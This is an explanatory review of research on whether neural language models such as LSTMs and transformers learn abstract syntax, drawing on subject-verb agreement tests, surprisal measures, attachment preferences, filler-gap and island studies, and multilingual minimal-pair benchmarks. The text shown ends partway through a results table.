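# Whether neural language models learn abstract syntax: evidence from agreement and attachment tests

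## What the question means and how a language model is tested on syntax

A neural language model is a network trained to assign a probability to the next word of a text, or to a word hidden inside it, given the words around it. It is trained on plain text in which nobody has marked the subjects, verbs or phrases. Syntax is the part of grammar that groups words into phrases and phrases into sentences, and since the early 1990s researchers have asked how much of it a network can learn from such text. The answer matters to linguists because many of them hold that a child could not learn a language without an inborn preference for rules stated over phrase structure. Standard networks have no such preference designed into them, as Linzen and Baroni (2020) point out in *Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning*.

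### Word order and phrase structure

English present-tense verbs agree with their subjects in number, so a singular subject takes "is" and a plural one takes "are". *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg, 2016), which tested networks on agreement in Wikipedia text, uses the example "the keys to the cabinet are on the table". A learner that had only word order to use might learn to match the verb to the nearest noun on its left. Here that noun is "cabinet", which is singular, so the learner would wrongly produce "the keys to the cabinet is".

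A rule based on phrases gives the correct verb form. In the phrase "the keys to the cabinet", the head noun, "keys", determines the number of the whole phrase. "Cabinet" is inside a smaller phrase, "to the cabinet", so its number doesn't affect the verb. Linguists call a noun like "cabinet" an attractor when it stands between the subject and the verb and differs from the subject in number. People sometimes mistakenly make the verb agree with it.

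Linzen and colleagues constructed sentence openings for which the word-order rule "match the first noun" also fails. After "the toys of the boy", the next verb should be plural because its subject is "toys". After "the toys that the boy", the next verb should be singular, as in "the toys that the boy likes", because it belongs to a relative clause (a clause that modifies a noun) whose subject is "boy". The two openings have the same nouns in the same positions and differ in one small function word. Counting words back from the verb also fails, because any number of words can come between the subject and the verb. In one of their examples, the ten words "on the far right that's quite old and run down" separate the subject noun "building" from its verb.

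In most sentences, the subject noun is also the noun nearest the verb, as in "the lawyers are", so matching the verb to the nearest noun gives the same result as matching it to the subject. A network could do well on a random sample of English without learning any syntax. Testers therefore have to find or build sentences in which the two rules give different verb forms.

### What the networks compute

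A neural language model represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers, and training gives similar vectors to words that occur in similar contexts. During training, a program gives the model the start of a sentence, such as "the children went outside to", and the model outputs a probability for every word in its vocabulary. The program then adjusts the model's weights slightly to raise the probability of the word that actually came next, "play".

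A recurrent network (RNN) processes the sentence from left to right and keeps a single vector, the hidden state, as its record of everything so far. If h(t) is the state after t words and x(t+1) is the vector of the next word, the new state is

h(t+1) = f(h(t), x(t+1))

where the trained weights determine f. The network has no access to any state before h(t). A long short-term memory network (LSTM), the kind of RNN in most of the early studies, adds gates: learned controls over how much of the state each new word overwrites. Gates help the network carry information across longer stretches, but the bottleneck remains. By the time an LSTM has processed "the keys to the cabinet", whatever it retains about "keys" has had to survive three updates inside one vector, the last of them for a noun of the opposite number.

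The transformer, the architecture of current large language models, does not use recurrence. Instead, it uses an operation called attention, which computes a weighted combination of the vectors at other positions for each position. Information stored at the word "keys" therefore stays directly available however many words follow. Some transformers, such as Google's BERT, predict a hidden word from the text on both sides of it. To test these models, a researcher masks the verb and compares the probabilities the model assigns to candidate words.

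Neither architecture has a component for "subject" or "phrase". If a trained network contains anything of the kind, training put it there.

### Surprisal and minimal pairs

Many of the tests work with the negative logarithm of a word's probability, its surprisal:

surprisal(w) = −log p(w | preceding words)

A word with probability 1 has surprisal 0, and surprisal rises as the probability falls. Surprisal also correlates with how much difficulty human readers have with a word, which makes it a convenient scale for comparing models with people.

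Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that after "the keys to the cabinet" a model gives "are" a probability of 0.08 and "is" a probability of 0.02. In logarithms to base 2, whose unit is the bit:

surprisal(are) = −log₂ 0.08 ≈ 3.64 bits

surprisal(is) = −log₂ 0.02 ≈ 5.64 bits

The difference is 2 bits. A difference between logarithms is the logarithm of a ratio, so it equals log₂(0.08 / 0.02) = log₂ 4, and the model gives the correct verb four times the probability of the wrong one. Each additional bit doubles that ratio. A difference of zero means the model has no preference, and a negative difference means it gives the wrong verb a higher probability. In natural logarithms, the difference is 1.39 but the ratio is still 4, so a reader needs to know the base to convert a published difference into a ratio.

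"The keys to the cabinet are" and "the keys to the cabinet is" form a minimal pair, two sentences that differ only in the feature under test. The usual score is the percentage of pairs in which the correct member gets the higher probability. This measure is lenient because it compares only the two verb forms and ignores the probability given to other words. In the invented example, 90 per cent of the probability goes to words other than "is" and "are". *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically* (Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues, 2018) reports that in its meaningless test sentences neither form of the verb was ever the most probable next word.

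*Neural Language Models as Psycholinguistic Subjects* (2019) applies the method beyond verbs, to what it calls syntactic state, the information held partway through a sentence about what still has to come. After "as the doctor studied the textbook", the sentence still needs a main clause, so a full stop there should have high surprisal.

Pairs are necessary because probability and grammaticality are different things. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, show this with GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, which assigns a lower probability to "the moons emerge" than to the ungrammatical "the moon emerge". People on Earth seldom have occasion to write about several moons. To separate the two influences, Hu and colleagues write the probability of a string of words s as a sum over the messages m that somebody might want to express:

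P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) · P(g | m) · P(m)

Here g is 1 if the speaker follows the grammar in wording the message and 0 if the speaker slips, and the sum runs over both cases. They assume that each message has one grammatical wording, that slips have a small probability ε which varies little between messages, and that a slip usually lands close to the intended wording. For a grammatical string s that expresses m, nearly all the probability then comes from m itself, so log P(s) ≈ log P(m). An ungrammatical string s′ one slip away can arise only through error, so log P(s′) ≈ log P(m) + log ε + log A, where A is a roughly constant factor that accounts for the number of possible slips and the nearby messages. Subtracting the second log probability from the first cancels log P(m) and leaves approximately −log ε − log A, the drop in log probability due to the error.

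The probability of the message cancels out only if both sentences in the pair express the same message. For example, "Cordelia went to the store herself" is grammatical and "he went to the store herself" is not, but a good model might well give the second a higher probability because sentences about "he" are much more common than sentences about Cordelia.

Evelina Leivada and colleagues object to comparing the probabilities of paired sentences. They argue that people can judge a sentence without a second one beside it, and that if probability revealed grammaticality, some threshold should divide grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. In reply, Hu and colleagues say their derivation predicts that no such threshold exists. To test this, they pooled grammatical and ungrammatical sentences from five English datasets and scored them with GPT-2 and the much larger Llama-3-70B. On a scale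 where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation, no version of the probability score exceeded 0.75, although the same models chose the grammatical sentence in about 80 per cent of minimal pairs. Hu and colleagues think asking a model whether a sentence is grammatical is a worse test, because the answer also depends on what the model has learned about the word "grammatical".

This is a good defence of the comparison, but it supports only part of what people want to conclude. A difference within a matched pair can show that the network's probabilities are sensitive to the error, but not how the network arrives at them. For example, a network that always matched the verb to the nearest noun would pass every agreement pair without an attractor.

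### High and low attachment

In agreement one answer is right. Other phrases have two legitimate structures, and there a tester can find out which one a model's probabilities favour. Davis and van Schijndel (2020), in *Recurrent Neural Network Language Models Always Learn English-Like Relative Clause Attachment*, use "the nephew of the teacher that was divorced", a phrase from earlier research on human readers. Its two structures are:

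High: (the nephew (of the teacher) (that was divorced))

Low: (the nephew (of (the teacher (that was divorced))))

The phrase "nephew of the teacher that was divorced" has two readings. With high attachment, "of the teacher" and "that was divorced" both modify "nephew", so the nephew is divorced. With low attachment, the relative clause is part of the smaller phrase headed by "teacher", so the teacher is divorced. The names come from the tree diagram, in which "nephew" sits above "teacher". Word order alone does not decide between the readings, though English readers lean towards low attachment and Spanish readers towards high.

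Agreement can be used to measure a model's attachment preference. In "the nephew of the teachers that was divorced", the singular "was" fits only "nephew" and forces the high reading. In "the nephews of the teacher that was divorced", it fits only "teacher" and forces the low one. Davis and van Schijndel subtract the surprisal of "was" in the second phrase from its surprisal in the first, so a positive result indicates a preference for low attachment and a negative result a preference for high. Both phrases are grammatical, so the result measures a preference and can be scored as correct or incorrect only by comparison with what people do. A positive result is also ambiguous because the low noun is the nearest noun, and a network with a recency bias, a tendency to relate each new word to the closest suitable earlier one, would produce a positive result too.

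### What "abstract" may require

In most of this research, an abstract syntactic representation is an internal state that encodes a structural relation, such as "subject of this verb", regardless of the particular words. Researchers set different requirements for it, which accounts for some of their disagreement. Four requirements recur, and a network could meet one and fail another.

An abstract syntactic rule should hold for new words. In *Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers*, Wei, Garrette and colleagues (2021) contrast an idealised rule learner with an item-specific learner, which works like a look-up table of words that have occurred together. The item-specific learner gets "dogs bark" right if that pair was in its training text, but otherwise has no basis for choosing the verb form. The rule learner needs only the information that "dogs" is plural and that "bark"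 is the plural form. Wei and colleagues add a third possibility, a learner that has the rule but misclassifies some rare words as singular or plural. This learner makes mistakes on rare verbs despite having the rule, so such errors alone cannot show that the rule is missing.

Behavioural tests, which use only the model's output, can address this requirement directly. A tester can pair familiar words that never occurred together in training. Gulordava and colleagues replaced the content words of real sentences at random, so that "it presents the case for marriage equality and states" became "it stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds", where word meaning does not help in choosing between "finds" and "find". In *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence*, Studdiford and Misra (2026) gave two models that accept images a pair of new nouns. They trained only the vectors for those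 nouns, on pictures of one imaginary creature or several, with captions that did not show whether the noun was singular or plural. Both models then favoured the matching verb more often than chance in sentences without a picture.

A model that has learned abstract syntax should follow structure when structure and word order conflict. Sentences with attractors create one such conflict, and English questions can create another. Turning "the zebra does chuckle" into "does the zebra chuckle?" fits two rules, "move the main clause's auxiliary to the front" and "move the first auxiliary to the front". For "your zebras that don't dance do chuckle", the first rule gives "do your zebras that don't dance chuckle?" and the second gives the ungrammatical "don't your zebras that dance do chuckle?" Linzen and Baroni describe an experiment in which Thomas McCoy and colleagues trained networks only on examples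 that fit both rules, then tested them on sentences where the rules give different results.

Behaviour can show this too, if the test sentences exclude every surface rule that would give the same answers. This is hard to do. In *Overestimation of Syntactic Representation in Neural Language Models*, Kodner and Gupta (2020) reproduced a published positive result with two models that had no syntax to draw on: an n-gram model, which predicts from the last few words, and an LSTM trained on scrambled input.

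An abstract syntactic representation should be shared across constructions. For example, a model should use the same representation of "subject" whether a prepositional phrase or a relative clause follows the noun. Human attachment seems to rely on something shared in this way, since Davis and van Schijndel cite psycholinguistic evidence that how people attach prepositional phrases influences how they attach relative clauses. The behavioural evidence for models is indirect. In *The Grammar of Transformers*, Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026) reviewed 337 articles and found that models which do well on one part of BLiMP, a large collection of English minimal pairs, tend to do well on the others. They take this to suggest a general syntactic ability. They may be right, but the same result could arise if bigger models with more training text were better at many unrelated patterns.

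Finally, the model's predictions should depend on it. Researchers often train a small separate classifier, called a probe, to recover a feature from a network's internal vectors, such as whether the subject is plural. If the probe succeeds, the information is present, but the network may not use it. In the zebra experiments, probes could recover both the main clause's auxiliary and the irrelevant first auxiliary, regardless of which one the network used to form its questions.

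In *Representation in large language models*, the philosopher Cameron Yetman (2025) proposes four general conditions as jointly sufficient for an internal state to represent a feature: the state carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables behaviour that holds up under small changes of circumstance, and the state plays a causal part in producing that behaviour. Yetman leaves open whether all four are necessary. A map of Toronto carries information about the city's streets and about the ink available where it was printed, but only the information about the streets affects where its user walks.

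Behavioural tests cannot establish that last condition, because they don't examine the model's internal state. Researchers can test it directly with an intervention, in which they alter the state that seems to encode a plural subject, keep the sentence the same, and check whether the model favours a different verb. Only 19 per cent of the studies that Graichen and colleagues reviewed use interventions.

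### The two main views

One view is that a network trained to predict words in enough text learns hierarchical structure, the grouping of phrases inside phrases, because that structure helps it predict words. Gulordava and colleagues argued for this view, citing how networks handled long-distance agreement in four languages, even in nonsense sentences.

On the other view, the networks rely on surface cues, such as the nearest noun or familiar combinations of words, which match the syntax often enough for the networks to pass most tests. Davis and van Schijndel argue that the difference is especially hard to detect in English, because English readers prefer low attachment and a recency bias would produce the same preference.

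Familiar word pairings can be a route to the agreement rule as well as a substitute for it. In *Collocational bootstrapping*, Hobbs and McCoy (2026) trained networks on artificial text and varied how predictably particular subjects went with particular verbs. The networks learned agreement robustly over a range of predictability that includes speech addressed to children. A model's sensitivity to familiar pairings is therefore weak evidence that it lacks the rule. Sentences in which the familiar pairing and the rule require different verbs give much better evidence of whether it has the rule.

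## The case from agreement that models learn abstract syntax

To choose reliably between "is" and "are" in an agreement test, a network has to identify the verb's subject, and no word-order rule does that in every sentence. If a network still chooses correctly where word-order rules fail and word meanings don't help, the simplest explanation is that it has some internal equivalent of "subject". Linzen and colleagues wrote in 2016 that success at agreement would be "highly suggestive" of an ability to master hierarchical structure, but their own language model did badly. Within two years other researchers had trained networks of the same type that did well, and the case now rests mostly on those results.

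### Networks trained directly on number

Linzen and colleagues took their test items from Wikipedia. A program looked for sentences of fewer than 50 words with a present-tense verb and cut each one off just before the verb, leaving an opening such as "the keys to the cabinet". The verb in the original sentence supplied the right answer, so nobody had to find the subjects by hand. This produced about 1.35 million items. They used 9 per cent for training and 90 per cent for testing, because sentences that can separate syntax from word order are rare and a small test set would have contained very few.

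The network was a small LSTM with 50 hidden units. It received each common word as an arbitrary code without its spelling, so it couldn't use the "-s" at the end of "keys" and had to learn from context which nouns were plural. Rarer words, about a tenth of the text, appeared as part-of-speech labels, which do distinguish singular from plural. The team trained networks of this design on four tasks.

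| Training task | Input | Output the network learned to give | Errors, all test items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number prediction | "the keys to the cabinet" | singular or plural | 0.83% |
| Verb inflection | the same opening, plus the singular form of the coming verb | singular or plural | 0.80% |
| Grammaticality judgement | a whole sentence, with the verb's number flipped in half the cases | grammatical or ungrammatical | 2.5% |
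| Language modelling | "the keys to the cabinet" | the next word | 6.78% |

The verb inflection task gives the network the verb, whose meaning can help identify the subject. In "people from the capital often eat pizza", only people can eat, so the network can find the subject without any syntax. Having the verb made almost no difference to the error rate.

To provide a baseline for these overall figures, Linzen and colleagues also trained networks that received only the nouns of each opening, in order. A network given only common nouns erred on 4.2 per cent of items, and one also given pronouns and names erred on 4.5 per cent. About 95 per cent of the items can therefore be answered from the sequence of nouns alone. The full network's advantage on the rest had to come from verbs and from function words such as "of" and "that", which show how the nouns relate to one another.

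Attractors made that advantage much larger. When the last noun before the verb differs in number from the subject, the rule "match the nearest noun" always gives the wrong answer. The noun-only networks got 46.4 and 40 per cent of such items wrong. The full network, trained on number prediction, got 6.5 per cent wrong when the subject was singular and 5.4 per cent when it was plural. Some sentences have several attractors before the verb and no other noun that matches the subject's number, as in "the roses in the vase by the door are red". With four attractors, the full network's error rate was 17.6 per cent, while the noun-only networks' rates were as high as 84 per cent. When no noun came between subject and verb, accuracy held up over gaps of up to 15 words, even though the two were adjacent or one word apart in most of the training items.

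The network made more errors on sentences with relative clauses. With one attractor, its error rate was 3.2 per cent when there was no relative clause, 9.9 per cent when a word like "that" introduced the clause, as in "the landmarks that this article lists here are", and 25 per cent when that word was missing. Linzen and colleagues concluded that the network had learned a decent amount of syntax but relied too heavily on function words to identify it. The network also tended to make errors on compounds such as "conservation refugees", where the second noun determines the number. In "the ship that the player drives has a very high speed", it predicted a plural verb although the sentence has no plural noun, possibly because "drives" can also be a plural noun.

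So an LSTM can learn to handle most of these sentences when it is trained only on grammatical number. Whether it would also learn to do so while being trained to predict words was a separate question.

### Why word prediction looked insufficient

The network trained as a language model made eight times as many errors as the one trained on number prediction. It also did worse than the noun-only networks, though those had been trained on verb number. On the items with the most attractors, it was wrong more than half the time. A network that had lost track of the subject and was guessing would be right about half the time, so the attractors must have biased its predictions towards the wrong verb.

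One obvious objection to this comparison is that the language model had to use its 50 units to predict 10,000 words, while the other networks needed theirs only for number. Linzen and colleagues therefore tested a far larger model released by Google, an LSTM with two layers of 8,192 units and just over a billion parameters (the adjustable weights of a network), trained on a billion words of text. They ran it on 500 sentences for each number of attractors. With one attractor, it made errors on 28.5 per cent of sentences, compared with 32.6 per cent for the small language model on the same sentences. With four attractors, it did worse than if it had always chosen the singular. Jean-Philippe Bernardy and Shalom Lappin, in *Using Deep Neural Networks to Learn Syntactic Agreement* (2017), put its error rate with four attractors at about 45 per cent.

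Linzen and colleagues ruled out the LSTM design as the cause, because the same design did well when trained to predict number. Model size and the amount of training text also seemed unlikely causes, because Google's model had vastly more of both. They therefore blamed the training task, concluding that predicting words does not by itself teach a network such dependencies and that engineers who need them should add explicit grammatical training. They also thought the result made these networks less plausible as models of how children learn, since nobody labels verbs as singular or plural for a child.

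The reasoning is sound only if the two language models they tested were about as good as LSTM language models could be. They trained their own language model only once because it was slow to train, compared with 20 times for the number predictor, and they used Google's model without modifying it.

### Nonsense sentences in four languages

Gulordava and colleagues tuned their language models much more thoroughly. They trained LSTMs on 90 million words of Wikipedia in each of four languages (Italian, English, Hebrew and Russian) and tried 68 combinations of settings per language. They kept the five models with the lowest perplexity, the standard measure of prediction error on unseen text. Because they selected models for word prediction, the selection itself could not explain good agreement scores.

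To check the earlier conclusion, they tested their English model on Linzen's test set. They sampled 2,000 sentences with no attractors, 2,000 with one and 2,000 with two, used every suitable sentence with three or four, and removed the 187 that also appeared in their training text. Their model greatly outperformed Google's model and came close to the LSTM that Linzen and colleagues had trained specifically to predict number. Contrary to the earlier conclusion, training on word prediction was enough for the task.

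A network could score well on real sentences without learning abstract syntax. In "dogs in the neighbourhood often bark", it could choose "bark" over "barks" because dogs bark and neighbourhoods do not. Gulordava and colleagues removed such clues from meaning by turning real sentences into nonsense.

Their program first searched a treebank, a collection of sentences with their grammatical structure marked, for types of construction in which two words always agree in number and at least three words separate them. One example is "it presents the case for marriage equality and states...", where "and" joins two verbs that share the subject "it". The program then made nine versions of each sentence by replacing every content word with a random word of the same part of speech and grammatical form. In the example, it kept "it", "the", "for" and "and". It avoided words often used as another part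 of speech, a common problem in English, where many plural nouns look like singular verbs. Given "it stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and", the model had to favour "finds" over "find".

This procedure removes familiar phrases as well as meaning, since people don't talk about "staying" a shuttle. It doesn't remove every surface cue. In this example, the noun nearest the verb, "insurance", is singular, so a network that matched the verb to the nearest noun would also choose "finds".

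For comparison, Gulordava and colleagues trained an LSTM limited to a five-word window. The figures below are percentages of correct choices, averaged over the five best models.

| Language | Real sentences tested | LSTM, real | LSTM, nonsense | Five-word LSTM, real | Five-word LSTM, nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 119 | 92.1 | 85.5 | 81.8 | 78.0 |
| English | 41 | 81.0 | 74.1 | 70.2 | 58.2 |
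| Hebrew | 373 | 94.7 | 80.8 | 90.9 | 77.5 |
| Russian | 442 | 96.1 | 88.8 | 91.5 | 85.7 |

A simpler model built from counts of five-word sequences scored between 43 and 62 per cent on the nonsense sentences, about the same as always choosing the more common verb form. So the LSTMs had learned something that counts of word sequences do not supply. It is less clear how much of this concerned long distances. On nonsense sentences, the LSTM with unlimited context beat the LSTM limited to five words by 16 points in English, but by only about three in Hebrew and Russian. The average number of words between the agreeing pair ranged from 3.6 to 4.5 across the languages, so in many items both words would have fitted inside the five-word window.

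Results also differed between constructions by more than the averages show. When a clause came between subject and verb, the Italian models scored 93.3 per cent on real sentences and 92.5 on nonsense, while the English models fell from 89.6 to 68.7 and the Hebrew models from 86.7 to 65.7. Gulordava and colleagues suggest that training on English does less to make a network track syntax, because English words carry few grammatical endings and often belong to several parts of speech. For English verbs joined by a conjunction, accuracy was higher on nonsense (82.5 per cent) than on real sentences (67.5), because some of the real sentences were ambiguous. After "if you have any questions or", for example, both "need" and "needs" are possible if the word is a noun. The test had only 41 real English sentences, so a few problematic ones can change the English figures considerably. The Italian result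 is the best evidence here that a network can apply agreement without help from meaning.

The team also tested native Italian speakers, recruited online, who saw the same sentence openings and chose between the singular and plural forms, with an average of 9.5 judgements per item. The speakers were right on 94.5 per cent of the real sentences and 88.4 per cent of the nonsense ones, while the LSTM was right on 92.1 and 85.5 per cent. Accuracy was therefore about six points lower on nonsense for the people and between six and seven points lower for the LSTM. A drop in accuracy on nonsense does not by itself show that a network lacks the rule, because by that reasoning the Italian speakers would lack it too.

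People and networks also tended to have trouble with the same sentences. In one nonsense phrase, roughly "orchard of rules truly pedestrian", the adjective was meant to modify "orchard", but both the speakers and the model preferred to apply it to the nearer noun, "rules". Attractors lowered accuracy for both people and the model, more steeply in nonsense sentences than in real ones.

Gulordava and colleagues tentatively concluded that language models of this kind can construct abstract grammatical representations. They argue that the models are unlikely to have relied on memorised sequences, because the words in between vary and the constructions are rare, averaging fewer than 1 per cent of sentences even in Hebrew, where they are most common. If they are right, ordinary text contains enough information for a learner with no built-in preference for phrase structure to acquire some syntax.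 Models may acquire it because it helps them predict words. Consistent with this, among the 68 models trained for each language, those that predicted words better also did better at agreement, with correlations between perplexity and accuracy from −0.55 in Hebrew to −0.78 in English.

### Network size, training and built-in structure

Kuncoro, Dyer and colleagues at DeepMind independently reached the same conclusion in *LSTMs Can Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies Well, But Modeling Structure Makes Them Better* (2018). They kept Linzen's data and the word-prediction task and varied the number of hidden units. Their error rates, in per cent, appear below beside the original ones, some of which they had to estimate from a chart.

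| Language model | No attractor | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linzen and colleagues, 50 units | 6.8 | 32.6 | about 50 | about 65 | about 70 |
| Kuncoro and colleagues, 50 units | 2.4 | 8.0 | 15.7 | 26.1 | 34.7 |
| Kuncoro and colleagues, 150 units | 1.5 | 4.5 | 9.0 | 14.3 | 17.6 |
| Kuncoro and colleagues, 350 units | 1.3 | 3.0 | 5.7 | 9.7 | 13.8 |
| Google's model, run again | 2.8 | 8.0 | 14.0 | 21.8 | 20.0 |

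Kuncoro and colleagues stress capacity, and their figures support this for sentences with several attractors. Going from 50 units to 350 cuts the error rate with four attractors from 34.7 to 13.8 per cent. But the largest single improvement in the table came with no change in size. With one attractor, errors at 50 units fell from 32.6 to 8.0 per cent, which must be due to better training settings. The results for the Google model also differ. Linzen and colleagues had measured 28.5 per cent errors with one attractor, while the rerun of the same published model on a similar sample gave 8.0. Chance in the choice of 500 sentences can hardly explain so large a difference, so it probably comes from how the two groups ran the model.

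Either way, the 2016 argument by elimination no longer holds. With four attractors, the 350-unit language model, which had no information about number except the text, made fewer errors than the 50-unit network trained only on number (13.8 against 17.6 per cent).

Kuncoro and colleagues then asked whether a network with phrase structure built in would do better still. They used recurrent neural network grammars, which predict a sentence's words together with its tree. These networks keep a stack, a list of the pieces of the sentence built so far. For "the flowers in the vase are blooming", the network first combines "the" and "flowers" into one vector for the phrase. It then does the same for "the vase", "in the vase", and finally "the flowers in the vase". When it reaches the verb, the stack has only three items, one of which represents the entire subject. An LSTM processing the same words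 and brackets in sequence would have read fifteen symbols by then. Combining phrases in this way encourages the network to represent "the flowers in the vase" as something like "flowers", because "vase" is nested two phrases deeper.

The grammars had an error rate of 8.9 per cent with four attractors, averaged over ten training runs, compared with 14.1 per cent for the best ordinary LSTM. With two attractors the difference was negligible. The improvement came from combining each finished phrase into a single vector, not from access to the trees. An ordinary LSTM trained on the same trees, written out as brackets between the words, did no better than one trained on words alone.

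The trees came from a separate parser that had the whole sentence, including the verb, so they might have revealed the answer. But when Kuncoro and colleagues had the grammar build its own tree from the words before the verb, its error rate with four attractors fell further, to 7.1 per cent.

This result complicates the positive case. Building in phrase structure removed a third or more of the errors on hard sentences, so the ordinary LSTM had not fully learned to use that structure. The grammars were also slightly worse than the LSTM at predicting words (perplexity 77.9 against 72.6), even though they were better at agreement. Better word prediction therefore goes with better agreement among LSTMs, but not always across networks of different designs.

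Kuncoro and colleagues raised a further problem when they presented their own work. Almost 95 per cent of the test sentences have no attractor, and in around 80 per cent of those with several, the subject is the first noun. An LSTM could therefore do well by storing the number of the first noun and ignoring the others. They built a control set without that correlation and found that first nouns had confounded the LSTM's results. Gulordava's nonsense sentences do not rule out this strategy, because replacing the words does not change the order of the subject and attractors.

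Even so, the basic finding won wide acceptance. *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (2019), an analysis of individual units inside a network, describes the LSTM's success at long-distance agreement as robustly established, although Marvin and Linzen had by then found considerable room for improvement on harder sentences built from templates. Transformers soon did better. In a reading-group post, Jia (2019) reports Yoav Goldberg's result that BERT's error rate was only 3 to 4 per cent whether a sentence had one attractor or four. Jia warns against comparing this directly with the LSTM results, since BERT also sees the words after the verb and Goldberg prepared the data differently. The flat error rate is still notable because the LSTMs had all become less accurate as attractors were added.

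### Garden paths, gaps and islands

A network might have learned a trick specific to verb number rather than syntax in general. The case for abstract syntax is stronger if the same networks also respond to structure in sentences where agreement plays no part. Several studies from 2018 and 2019 used surprisal to test this in two models from the agreement studies, Google's large LSTM and the smaller one from Gulordava and colleagues.

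"The woman brought the sandwich from the kitchen tripped on the carpet" is grammatical, but most readers stumble at "tripped" because they have taken "brought" as the main verb. It begins a shortened relative clause (the woman who was brought the sandwich). Psychologists call this a garden-path sentence. *RNNs as psycholinguistic subjects* (Futrell, Wilcox and colleagues, 2018) compared it with versions that prevent the misreading, either by adding "who was" or by replacing "brought" with "given", which cannot be a main verb here. In both LSTMs, the surprisal of "tripped" was highest in the garden-path version. The five words just before "tripped" are identical in every version, so the difference must have come from information the network carried forward from earlier in the sentence.

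The match with human readers was incomplete. "Given" is enough to rule out the wrong reading, yet "tripped" still had higher surprisal after "the woman given the sandwich" than after "the woman who was given the sandwich". The networks seem to have used the verb form only as partial evidence that a relative clause had begun, although it is conclusive. Futrell and colleagues also had the networks finish sentences that began with one relative clause inside another, such as "the manuscript that the author who the editor...", which needs three verb phrases to complete. Neither network did this reliably, but people manage it only about half the time. A clearer failure was that neither network learned where English allows reflexive pronouns such as "herself", or words such as "any" that need a negative or similar context.

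The relation between a question word and a missing phrase gives a more demanding test. In "I know what the lion devoured at sunrise", the verb "devoured" has no object after it, and "what" stands in for one. Linguists call "what" the filler and the empty position the gap. Each requires the other, so a network that has learned the relation should expect a gap after a filler and no gap without one. Wilcox, Levy and colleagues (2018), in *What do RNN Language Models Learn about Filler-Gap Dependencies?*, measured both expectations at once with four versions of each sentence. The surprisals here are invented for illustration, and each is the total for "at sunrise":

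| Sentence | Grammatical? | Surprisal of "at sunrise" |
|---|---|---|
| I know that the lion devoured a gazelle at sunrise | yes | 10 bits |
| I know what the lion devoured a gazelle at sunrise | no | 11 bits |
| I know that the lion devoured at sunrise | no | 14 bits |
| I know what the lion devoured at sunrise | yes | 11 bits |

When the object is present, changing "that" to "what" raises the surprisal by 1 bit, because the gap that "what" promised has not appeared. When the object is missing, the same change lowers it by 3 bits, because "what" accounts for the absence. The measure is the difference between these two effects:

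[S(what, object) − S(that, object)] − [S(what, gap) − S(that, gap)] = (11 − 10) − (11 − 14) = 4 bits

Subtracting twice removes any general effect of "what" being less common than "that", or of "devoured" rarely appearing without an object. If the network treated the question word and the gap as unrelated, the result would be zero. These LSTMs typically produce around 4 bits for simple sentences. Wilcox and colleagues found a clear positive result for gaps in subject, object and indirect-object position, and adding up to a dozen words between filler and gap barely weakened it. A model based on counts of five-word sequences gave exactly zero.

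Wilcox, Levy and Futrell (2019), in *What Syntactic Structures block Dependencies in RNN Language Models?*, then tested whether the filler-gap relation depends on structure or only on word order. In "the fact that the mayor knows who the criminal shot shocked the jury", the filler "who" belongs with the gap after "shot". The ungrammatical version gives "shot" an object, "the teller", and removes "the jury", so the gap comes after "shocked", in the main clause, while "who" is inside the subject. The filler precedes the gap in both sentences. In both networks, the measure was large for the grammatical sentence and fell sharply for the ungrammatical one. This is the expected result if the networks distinguish a filler above the gap in the tree from one that merely comes earlier.

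English also has structures called islands, and a filler outside an island cannot be linked to a gap inside it. A clause beginning with "whether" is an island, which is why "I know what Alex said whether your friend devoured at the party" is unacceptable. Islands are prominent in arguments that children must have innate knowledge of grammar, so it would matter if a general-purpose network learned them from text. Both LSTMs showed weaker expectations of gaps inside several kinds of island, including "whether" clauses, clauses beginning with "after", and most relative clauses, although the smaller model's result for "whether" clauses was less clear in the first study.

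Shammur Chowdhury and Roberto Zamparelli had proposed a simpler explanation for results like these, which is that complicated sentences weaken all of a network's expectations. The 2019 study tested this explanation with pronouns. After "the actress said whether they insulted", the networks favoured "her friends" over "his friends" as strongly as they did without "whether". The networks therefore carried information about the actress into the island but not the expectation of a gap, which is good evidence that the effect is more specific than one of complexity, at least for this island.

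Both networks failed on other islands. They did not learn that a gap cannot occur inside a phrase attached to a subject, as in "I know who the painting by fetched a high price", or the corresponding restriction on whole clauses used as subjects. Wilcox and colleagues call some of the behaviour "conspicuously un-humanlike". In their earlier study, they nevertheless count the successes as evidence against the need for a built-in preference for hierarchy, though they note that the networks had far more text to learn from than a child hears.

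### Agreement accuracy in recent models

The growth in training text may matter more for syntax than the move from LSTMs to transformers. *Generalizations across filler-gap dependencies in neural language models* (2024) cites work by Patil and colleagues in which LSTMs and transformers trained on equal amounts of data performed similarly on syntactic tests, although the transformers predicted words better. Current models train on far more than 90 million words, and they make very few agreement errors in English.

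The broadest measurements come from *MultiBLiMP 1.0* (Jumelet, Weissweiler et al., 2025), a collection of 128,321 minimal pairs in 101 languages. A program made each pair by taking a real sentence from a treebank and changing the number, person or gender of one word, turning "the boys walk" into "the boys walks". Such a change is not an error in every language. In Turkish, a plural subject can take a singular verb, and usually does, so a model would be marked wrong for correctly preferring the singular. To exclude such cases, the program checked how consistently subjects and verbs agreed in the treebanks and dropped the patterns where agreement was optional.

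Jumelet and colleagues tested 42 large language models. The table shows the percentage of pairs that some of the larger models got right, with languages grouped by how much text they have on the web. Qwen3 is the chat version, and the others are base models, which have not been trained as assistants.

| Model | English | Well-represented languages | Middle group | Poorly represented languages | All |
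|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 99.0 | 97.8 | 93.9 | 81.1 | 90.2 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 98.6 | 98.0 | 96.3 | 78.3 | 90.2 |
| OLMo 2, 32 billion | 99.5 | 92.5 | 84.6 | 74.4 | 82.7 |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 98.3 | 94.8 | 89.9 | 74.1 | 85.3 |

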